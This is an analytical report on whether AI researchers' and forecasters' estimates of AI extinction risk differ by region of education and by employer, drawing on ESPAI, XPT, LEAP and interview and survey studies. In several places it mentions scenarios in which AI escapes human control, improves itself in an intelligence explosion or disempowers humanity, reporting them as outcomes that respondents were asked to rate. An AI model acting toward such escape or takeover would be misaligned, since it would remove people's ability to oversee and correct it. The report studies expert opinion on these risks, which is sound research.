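# Do estimates of AI risk differ by forecasters' region and institution?

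## What is being estimated, by whom, and how groups are compared

Estimates of AI risk are the probabilities people assign to harms from artificial intelligence (AI), ranging from lost jobs to human extinction. Researchers gather them through surveys of experts, polls of the public and forecasting tournaments, in which participants predict events and debate their predictions. A person's estimate for the worst outcomes is informally called p(doom). These estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and a remark by Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust.

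This report also asks whether estimates differ systematically by where forecasters live or studied and by where they work. Some gaps between groups are large, but the largest recorded ones do not appear to be between regions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found a median extinction estimate of 10% among AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for Europe and North America. The median was 5% for researchers in both universities and industry. The gaps are far wider between AI specialists and generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, and between ordinary AI researchers and people who attend a public event about AI and extinction.

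### Probabilities that nobody can check yet

A subjective probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 5% probability should think five cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The number depends on what that person knows and assumes, so two people can give different numbers for the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Forecasts of repeated events can be checked against outcomes. If a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on a few hundred different days, it should rain on about one in twenty of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, and because extinction has never happened, there is no past frequency to start from either. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of extinction by then, since that forecaster also thought survival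 more likely. The betting test also fails, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct.

Forecasters can build a track record on shorter-term questions, but so far that record is limited. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. A good score on next year's questions is also weak evidence of skill on a question about the end of the century. Scribner reports that Hinton himself thinks anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess.

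Groups' beliefs can be compared even when nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, because what people believe can be measured.

### Events of very different size

The term "AI risk" covers many different harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers risks ranging from effects on the labour market to loss of control over AI systems. Some harms entail others. Extinction entails the death of more than 10% of humanity, which entails more than a million deaths, so a consistent forecaster must give extinction the lowest probability of the three for the same cause and deadline. Other harms can't be ordered this way. AI could permanently disempower humanity, leaving people with no say over their future, without killing anyone. Mass job loss might occur without any deaths, or long before them.

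Confusing these events produces spurious disagreement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025. The experts who rated dangerous AI capabilities gave them, on average, a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments add no new AI safeguards. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the two main groups of forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and 0.35%. The later estimate is at least sixty times as high, but it includes far less severe events. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths as catastrophic, or 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The XPT threshold was about 800 million deaths.

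A question's deadline also affects estimates, though sometimes less than one would expect. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and asked others the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. The median was 5% for both questions, and the mean was 16.2% without the deadline and 14.4% with it.

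### Three ways of asking

An expert survey starts with a list of people the researchers consider qualified. For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues contacted everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. About 15% (2,778 people) responded, and each saw only some of the questions. Saeri and colleagues used a variant called the Delphi method. Their experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could revise their answers over three rounds.

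Public polls try to survey a sample that resembles a country's adult population, so they are the natural choice for comparing countries. But many of them ask how worried people are, not how likely they think an event is. Grace and colleagues had this problem when they asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve. Respondents might rate a scenario as concerning because they think it likely or because it would be dreadful, and researchers can't tell which from the answers.

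In a forecasting tournament, participants give explicit probabilities and have some incentive to be accurate or persuasive. The XPT brought together domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a risk, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much.

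*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project, LEAP, that mixes the three approaches. LEAP recruited 339 experts from industry, academia and policy to make monthly forecasts, and superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the organisers describe a round that asked all three groups about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately about smaller harms.

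### Why the average depends on the average

Suppose nine people give these estimates, in per cent:

0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60

The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 15.9%, because the three highest answers pull it up. If the last person says 90% instead of 60%, the mean rises to 19.2% and the median does not change. Real answers to the undated ESPAI extinction question were similar, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A headline writer could accurately report either number.

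When most answers are high, the few low ones pull the mean below the median. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey, asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching roughly human level. The median was 75% and the mean 62%. When the time frame was two years, the mean was higher than the median, at 19% compared with 10%.

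Medians also have a weakness. People tend to pick round numbers, so a median can stay the same as answers change and then jump. If one of the two people who said 5% in the list above had said 10% instead, the median would double to 10%, while the mean would rise only from 15.9% to 16.4%. A gap between medians of 5% and 10% may therefore reflect a broad difference in outlook or a few people near the middle choosing the next round number. To tell which, readers need the whole distribution, or at least the mean as well.

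### What "region" and "institution" mean

Suppose a researcher holds Indian citizenship, took a first degree in Delhi, lives in London and works for an American company. ESPAI's regional breakdown would put this person in Asia because it uses place of undergraduate study. A British opinion poll would count the same person as a resident of Britain, a study that sorted by nationality would use India, and one that sorted by the employer's headquarters would use the United States. Place of study gives some indication of early training and networks, while residence is a better guide to the news a person reads and the government whose policies apply. A result based on one of these classifications can't be applied to another without an argument for doing so.

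Institutional position is equally ambiguous, because it can mean employer, discipline or role. Employers include universities, AI companies, safety organisations and governments. Even a single category such as "industry" in a survey table may cover both a frontier AI company, which develops the most capable general-purpose models, and a bank with a small machine-learning team. People with the same employer can also differ in discipline, like economists and computer scientists at one university, or in role. A safety researcher and a sales manager at the same company have different reasons to think about extinction.

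The split between domain experts and superforecasters divides people by the kind of skill for which organisers selected them, not by region or institution, and superforecasters work at many kinds of institutions. A large gap between the two groups in the XPT therefore does not show that employers shape estimates.

### When a gap counts as systematic

A difference between groups is systematic if it recurs across samples, persists when everyone is asked the same question in the same words, exceeds sampling error, and remains after adjusting for other traits that differ between the groups. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

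Even a well-known gap between groups may not recur in another survey. In spring 2026 the LEAP organisers asked how important a technology AI will be by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports nearly the same answers from both groups. Experts put 35% on AI becoming comparable to electricity and 24% on the next level up, comparable to agriculture, while superforecasters put 34% and 23%. This is evidence against the idea that experts expect more from AI across the board, but it doesn't overturn the XPT result, because the question was about importance rather than harm.

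Sampling error can be large when answers vary this much. On the undated ESPAI extinction question, the standard deviation (how widely answers spread around the mean) was 23 percentage points. With 100 respondents from each of two regions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their means would be about 6.4 points, so a five-point gap could be due to chance. With 600 from each, the margin falls to 2.6 points. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues drew on 37 countries, but 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. The panel can't support fine regional comparisons because fewer than 60 members came from the rest of the world, and as few as 34 of the whole panel rated some of the risks.

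Adjustment accounts for traits that are correlated, such as region and employer. Suppose company researchers everywhere say 10% and academics everywhere say 5%. A region where 80% of respondents work for companies will average 9%, and a region where 20% do will average 6%. The three-point gap accurately describes the regional averages, but it disappears when company researchers are compared only with other company researchers. A similar problem may affect comparisons in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe a 24% probability, while members of the Greek AI association gave it 6%. The survey's analysis describes this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That interpretation fits the low answer (8%) from a group of highly cited AI researchers, but a purely Greek sample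 cannot by itself separate the effect of discipline from that of country.

A comparison can also adjust for too much. If studying in one region makes people more likely to encounter arguments about AI safety, then controlling for familiarity with those arguments removes part of the region's effect on their estimates.

The size of a gap also depends on the scale. A move from 0.01% to 0.35% is only 0.34 percentage points, but it is a 35-fold increase in odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). The table shows both measures. The Harvard median fell in the 40% to 60% answer range, which the table treats as 50%.

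| Groups | Event | Estimates | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who studied in Asia; in Europe or North America | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10%; 5% | 5 | 2.1 |
| AI conference participants; Greek AI association | Existential catastrophe, given human-level AI | 24%; 6% | 18 | 4.9 |
| Audience at a Harvard event; AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50%; 5% | 45 | 19 |
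| XPT domain experts; superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.35%; 0.01% | 0.34 | 35 |

The regional gap among AI researchers is not the largest on either scale, but the rows describe different events and none has passed the full test.

### Splitting a gap into parts

A recorded gap between two groups can be written as a sum:

**recorded group gap = difference in belief due to knowledge + shift due to incentives + effect of wording + effect of who answered**

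The knowledge term covers what people know about AI and which arguments they have heard. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Incentives include money, careers and national interest, whether they change what people believe or only what they are willing to report. Wording includes the order of questions and the form of the answer. The last term is the distortion that arises when respondents' views differ from those of the group they are supposed to represent.

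*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an almost identical version of the ESPAI extinction question to a Harvard audience before the event began. The mean was 50.5%, about 34 points above the AI researchers' 16.2%. The Harvard version added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank, but these changes probably explain only a little of the gap. When Grace and colleagues varied their own extinction question, the means stayed between 14.4% and 19.4%. More than two years of AI progress also separated the two surveys, which could have changed what people knew. Yet the ESPAI mean on this question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2% between the 2022 and 2023 editions, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Much of the remaining gap looks like self-selection, since people who choose to spend an evening on AI extinction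 are not a random sample of any population. One event is not enough to tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference between Harvard audiences and AI researchers.

The equation has one recorded number and four unknowns, so a single survey can almost never solve it. Researchers have to estimate the unknowns one at a time, by giving random halves of a sample different wordings, following up with people who did not reply, and comparing people who know the same things but work for different employers.

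The terms also interact. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. They suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might make them harder to sway. If so, the wording effect depends on knowledge, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the gap among the terms.

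The four terms also will not account for every disagreement between individuals. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. Any comparison of regions or institutions has to distinguish group differences from this individual variation.

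## AI researchers educated in Asia, Europe and North America

In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, the median estimate of extinction risk was 10% among researchers educated in Asia and 5% among those educated in Europe or North America. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. ESPAI also shows a regional difference in how soon researchers expect AI to outperform human workers, and the evidence for it is firmer than for the difference in extinction estimates.

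### Whom ESPAI counts as Asian

ESPAI samples authors by publication venue, not by country. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues, collected about 21,800 names and ended up with 18,459 working email addresses. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that authors from the original and added venues held similar opinions.

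These authors are grouped by where they did their undergraduate study. The "Asia" group leaves out anyone in Beijing or Bangalore who doesn't publish at the six venues, and it combines people educated in China, India and Japan, so a single figure for Asia could hide large differences between countries.

AI Impacts puts most questions to a random part of its sample, so the number of respondents varies a lot between questions. In the 2023 survey, 2,704 people estimated how good or bad advanced AI would be, and 1,714 estimated when it would arrive. The three versions of the extinction question had 1,321, 661 and 655 respondents. Splitting these groups by region makes them smaller still.

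### Researchers educated in Asia expect advanced AI sooner

ESPAI's main question about timing is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the whole sample, that year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

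In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents did, according to Grace and colleagues. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America.

The 11-year gap between regions is slightly smaller than the 13-year shift in the whole sample's forecast between 2022 and 2023. It is also smaller than the 17-year difference between the forecasts of respondents asked for a year given a probability and those asked for a probability given a year. This difference in wording probably didn't create the regional gap, because AI Impacts assigns the wording at random and each region should have received about the same mix.

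Career stage doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Even if researchers educated in Asia are younger or less established on average, that could produce an earlier regional forecast only if such researchers also expected HLMI sooner. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citation count on expected dates. Other traits might still matter, but the gap recurs in three samples over seven years and career stage doesn't appear to account for it, so it comes closer to being systematic than most differences reported in this field.

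### Two results about risk that seem to conflict

The 2023 survey also asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The table shows the median percentage for each outcome by place of first degree.

| Outcome for humanity | Asia | North America | Other location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 25 |
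| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Europe has no column of its own and presumably falls under "other location". The columns don't add up to 100 because they show medians, which don't have to total 100 even when each person's answers do.

"Extremely bad" gets 5% in every column, and the example that AI Impacts gives for it is human extinction. Yet on the separate extinction question the Asian median was 10%. These numbers are hard to square. The extinction question leaves open whether HLMI will ever arrive, while the question about outcomes takes its arrival for granted. If only HLMI could cause extinction, then for any one person

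**P(extinction) = P(HLMI) × P(extinction, given HLMI) ≤ P(extremely bad outcome, given HLMI)**

If every member of a group gives answers that satisfy this inequality, the group's medians also satisfy it. The North American medians (5% and 5%) satisfy it, but the Asian medians (10% and 5%) do not.

Shorter timelines can't remove the problem. Someone who expects HLMI soon may be more confident that it will arrive at all, which raises the first factor in the product. But even someone certain that HLMI will arrive should assign extinction no higher a probability than they assign to an "extremely bad" outcome.

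How people read the questions may be part of the explanation. The extinction question mentions "future AI advances", so some respondents may have been thinking of AI much less capable than HLMI. It also covers permanent disempowerment, which a respondent might classify as "on balance bad" if people still lived comfortably.

The same inconsistency appears across the whole sample, where the mean estimate was 9% for "extremely bad" and between 14.4% and 19.4% for extinction or disempowerment, depending on the version of the question. The format probably contributes, because respondents divide 100 points among five outcomes in one question, with only one outcome being extremely bad, and fill in a single blank in the other.

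The table also shows that researchers educated in Asia had medians five points higher than those educated in North America for both good outcomes, and five points lower for "on balance bad", so it is misleading to call them the pessimists. They may expect AI to have larger effects, for better or worse, which would fit with their earlier dates for HLMI. In the whole sample, 64% of respondents combined hope and fear in this way, giving some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Medians can't show whether this is more common among people educated in Asia.

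### How a few answers can double a median

Much of the conflict may come from people's habit of answering in round numbers, which can keep a median unchanged and then make it jump. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 guide to the survey's methods, illustrates this with the worst case, in which the least worried respondents all dropped out or skipped the question. The true median would then lie at the 45th or 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers, and the answer at both points is still 5%.

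The 2023 results also show how little it can take for the median to go from 5% to 10%.

| What respondents estimated | Share giving 10% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 38% | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 41% | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 47% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 51% | 10% | 19.4% |

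Between the last two rows, the share of people giving 10% or more rises by only four percentage points, while the median doubles and the mean rises by about a fifth.

The same arithmetic could reconcile the two Asian results. On the question about outcomes, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth of the sample answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and the median fell well within this group. The share giving 10% or more could have risen by almost 12 points without moving the median. On the extinction question with no deadline, a rise of about three points in that share would have been enough to double the median. So if researchers educated in Asia were slightly more worried than the rest, their median could easily be twice as high on one question and the same on the other.

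The regional medians show that at least half of the respondents educated in Asia gave extinction a 10% chance or more, while fewer than half of those educated in Europe or North America did. The preprint gives these medians without sample sizes or any measure of spread, so the shares behind them could be 51% and 49%, or 60% and 40%. If each region had 500 respondents, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such shares would be about six points, so a 20-point difference would be hard to dismiss as chance, but a two-point difference would not.

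Medians have also differed this much between surveys of very similar people. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues' review of earlier work, while ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. That ratio is larger than the one between ESPAI's regions, and region of study can hardly be the main reason for it, because both teams drew on the same two conferences.

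Grace and colleagues make a weaker claim that does hold up. They argue that the similar answers across regions, employers and question wordings are strong evidence that most AI researchers see a non-trivial risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This claim only requires every group's median to be at least 5%, so it doesn't matter whether the Asian figure is 5% or 10%.

### Career stage, employer and participation

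If researchers educated in Asia differ from the others in career stage or employer, that could explain some of the gap in extinction estimates. The published breakdowns allow only a rough check of this.

Researchers' estimates seem to vary little with citation count. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 57.8% of all participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59.0% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with more than 10,000. The share was lower, at 48.0%, among participants who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. A region with many newcomers could therefore look somewhat more worried than a region with many veterans, even if newcomers in both regions thought alike.

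Employer looks like a weak explanation for the regional difference, since researchers in universities and in industry had the same median estimate for extinction, 5%. But because answers cluster, medians can hide a moderate difference as well as exaggerate a small one. The two groups might still differ by several percentage points in the share of researchers who gave 10% or more.

Participation is another possible source of error, because people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. AI Impacts concludes that a survey without this imbalance would have found AI to be "sooner and more risky". That conclusion concerns the pooled result, and the correction would probably be small. For example, if 40% of respondents studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share of the sample to about 48%. If 53% of that group and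 43% of everyone else gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the correction would raise the overall share who did so by less than one point.

Having too few Asian respondents distorts the comparison between regions only if respondents in one region are unusual in a way that those elsewhere are not. For example, researchers who already fear AI might recognise the organisers' names and be keener to take part. AI Impacts expects such recognition to be stronger among people who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Europe or Asia. If so, it would raise the North American estimates and narrow the gap, so it's a poor explanation for a higher Asian median.

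Payment could have the opposite effect. The organisers offered $50 for taking part, after a paid group responded at a substantially higher rate in a pilot. But the payment service could not send rewards to some countries, where participants could only direct the money to charity. If some of those countries are in Asia, respondents there may have been more interested in the subject than people who answered for the money. This is speculative, and it would affect only respondents who still lived in those countries.

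Much of this uncertainty is avoidable, because AI Impacts has put the anonymised 2023 responses online and, in December 2024, published a reanalysis of the survey with its code. The most informative calculation would be the share of respondents in each region who gave 10% or more on each version of the extinction question. It could then be repeated among people with similar employers and years in the field. If the regional difference stayed about the same size in each comparison, neither employer nor career stage could explain it.

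The 2024 survey is the obvious place to check whether the result was repeated. In its announcement of the survey, AI Impacts describes researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no regional figures, so the announcement doesn't show whether the difference in extinction estimates recurred. A new median of 5% for Asia wouldn't settle the question, for the same reason that the old median of 10% didn't.

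### Researchers who work outside the West

Even a perfect analysis of ESPAI by place of study wouldn't show what researchers working in China or India think, because people may have moved since taking their first degree.

Panels of risk specialists don't fill this gap. The mostly Western Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues includes only 17 experts from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. A percentage based on 17 people has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points in either direction, and two people are too few to support any statistic about African experts.

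*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of AI experts in the United States and China as a simple step towards agreement on when AI development can safely continue. The experts would say what they think the risks are and which methods of dealing with each risk look most promising. The paper lists the survey as future work, which suggests that its authors knew of no existing one, though one may exist. They expect many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but think the survey could also reveal unexpected common ground across borders.

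They also predict that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent. ESPAI offers little support for this so far. The standard deviation of answers to the undated extinction question rose from 22.1 percentage points in 2022 to 23 in 2023, a period of rapid and very public progress in AI. But one year is a short time to test the prediction, and the standard deviation measures disagreement among individuals, which could stay the same even as country averages converged.

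A survey of experts in China and the United States would be much more useful for comparing risk estimates if it repeated ESPAI's extinction question word for word and recorded where people studied and where they work now. Analysts could then compare graduates of Chinese universities who stayed in China with those who moved to the United States. If the two groups gave similar estimates that differed from those of Americans who studied at home, early training would be a more plausible explanation than current surroundings. If the estimates of those who moved were closer to those of their American colleagues, current surroundings would look more important, although people who emigrate may have thought differently from the start.

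## Researchers in universities, AI companies and safety organisations

University and industry researchers in the 2023 ESPAI both gave a median extinction estimate of 5%. Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' medians also matched for the bad outcomes of HLMI, at 15% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". Industry respondents were a little more hopeful, with medians of 30% for "on balance good" and 12.75% for "extremely good", compared with 25% and 10% in academia.

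ESPAI's industry category includes companies far from the frontier, so its results are weak evidence that working for an AI company makes no difference to how people see the risk.

Staff at frontier AI companies could therefore hold very different views without moving the industry median. Suppose they make up a tenth of industry respondents, and 90% of them give extinction at least a 10% chance, compared with 44% of the others. Then 48.6% of all industry respondents give it at least a 10% chance, so the median stays below 10%. ESPAI also excludes company researchers who don't publish at its six venues. The matching medians are fairly good evidence about universities and the wider AI industry, but very weak evidence about frontier companies.

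### Frontier companies and universities on explosive growth

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven were research scientists at frontier AI companies, which they defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had left such a company. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five worked at other technology companies or at non-profits.

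The interviewers asked whether AI will automate AI research, and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems at an accelerating pace and eventually no longer need people. Some arguments for extinction risk depend on such an explosion, but the interviewers did not ask for a probability of extinction. The answers can't be converted into estimates of p(doom), because a person can expect an intelligence explosion and also expect it to go well.

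Most of the frontier-company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. The academics were more divided and more often named obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because people often can't recognise such an idea in advance. The academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth.

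The two groups broadly agreed that automated AI research would be dangerous, but agreed much less on how soon or how fast it would happen. Of the 25 participants, 20 named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the possibility of AI that repeatedly improves itself. In 18 interviews, participants said that automating AI research would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

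Even on speed, views did not divide cleanly between companies and universities. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one frontier-company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews, at least seven of them with people outside universities, since only nine participants were academics.

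These findings come from a small and unusual sample. Of the 182 people invited, 25 (14%) took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal networks or other participants' recommendations. With seven people in one group and nine in the other, even a large difference could be due to chance. For example, if six of the seven frontier researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

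The classification method is another weakness. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants into the categories used in their charts, and their sample prompt includes each participant's type of employer. If Claude associates frontier companies with belief in fast progress, the employer type could influence how it classifies an ambiguous answer. Repeating the classification with the employer hidden would be an easy way to check for this.

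The participants' descriptions of their workplaces don't depend on that classification. All the researchers at frontier companies were familiar with scenarios of self-improving AI and reported regular discussions of them at work. Academics often said they had given the subject little thought, and one warned that raising it at a university could get someone treated as a crackpot.

Employer is also hard to separate from region in these interviews. A professor from China reported that people there consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies care mainly about applications that make money. Participants with German and British perspectives described similar scepticism. Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative, but it raises the possibility that part of the apparent difference between companies and universities is a difference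 between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. Interviews with frontier developers in China and academics in the San Francisco Bay Area would help separate the effects of employer and region.

### What researchers worry about most

A much larger survey asked AI researchers about their concerns but did not ask for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

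The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses in the analysis amount to 4.3% of the people invited. The questionnaire was available only in English, and participants were unpaid.

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers and the public to have very different opinions, and found that they did differ on the benefits of AI. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. The two groups' views on harms were closer, and both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects. The researchers came from all over the world and the public sample only from Britain, but the study found no substantial differences between British researchers and the rest on the major issues.

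The survey also included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote a response, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

The 3.4% share for existential risk depends partly on how the researchers categorised the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Including these raises the share to at most 12%, because one answer could fall into several categories. Some of those answers have little to do with extinction, so the share who had such a catastrophe in mind is probably between 3.4% and 12%.

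Neither figure contradicts ESPAI's median of 5%. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides their uncertainty. They have a point about priorities, because ESPAI can't measure how often researchers think about extinction unprompted.

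The paper also interprets the answers as showing that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. That is harder to accept, because 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. However, the survey didn't define AGI, so some of those who agreed may have had a fairly modest system in mind.

The differences between sectors were mostly small. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI risk. They were more likely to name hype (7%, compared with 4% elsewhere) or jobs (9%, compared with 7%) as their main worry, and less likely to name the environment. O'Donovan and colleagues do not list existential risk among the sector differences they report. The result for hype also suggests that the mood researchers at frontier companies described to Field and colleagues is not typical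 of industry as a whole.

Researchers' beliefs about AGI predicted these worries much better than where they worked. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

### Estimates from people who work on AI safety

People whose job is to reduce existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in this field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. A quarter of them said 50% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in ESPAI.

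The question did not mention AI, however, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end human control of the future. At least one respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Applying these shares to the leaders' median gives about 17% and 8%. The higher figure is probably the better guess, since the median leader expected AGI by 2033. The adjustment is rough because the shares came from different people, who were asked about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

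Respondents also disagreed about what would count as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might still leave people with good lives. The group considered the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example by building a permanent authoritarian state, as well as the risk of AI systems escaping control. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing such seizures of power.

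The results of surveys of safety researchers depend heavily on which organisations took part. In August 2020, 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers responded to a survey. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was 20% that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

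On the second question, the five respondents who gave MIRI as their employer had a mean of 80%, while those at OpenAI had a mean of 21%, although both groups worked on long-term AI risk. Five people are too few to establish what MIRI staff in general think, but the survey was small, and leaving them out lowers its overall mean from 40% to 35%. Also leaving out those who gave no employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, lowers it to 28%, not far above the 2020 survey's 23%.

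The medians stay further apart, at 26% for that reduced group and 10% in 2020, so the mix of employers can't fully explain the difference. The 2020 survey offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have contributed by making low estimates seem more normal.

Even people in the field can misjudge their colleagues' risk estimates. Before the 2021 survey, its organiser predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from too little safety research above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who worked on technical safety or strategy at those organisations did so.

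The table sets these results side by side. The ESPAI figures for universities and industry make the only close comparison.

| Group | Date | Question | Sample | Median | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, universities | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | Part of 2,778 | 5% | ESPAI, industry |
| ESPAI, industry | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | Part of 2,778 | 5% | ESPAI, universities |
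| ESPAI, all employers | October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | Safety leaders, roughly |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 59 | 25% | ESPAI within 100 years, roughly |
| Safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 | 10% | 2021 safety survey, loosely |
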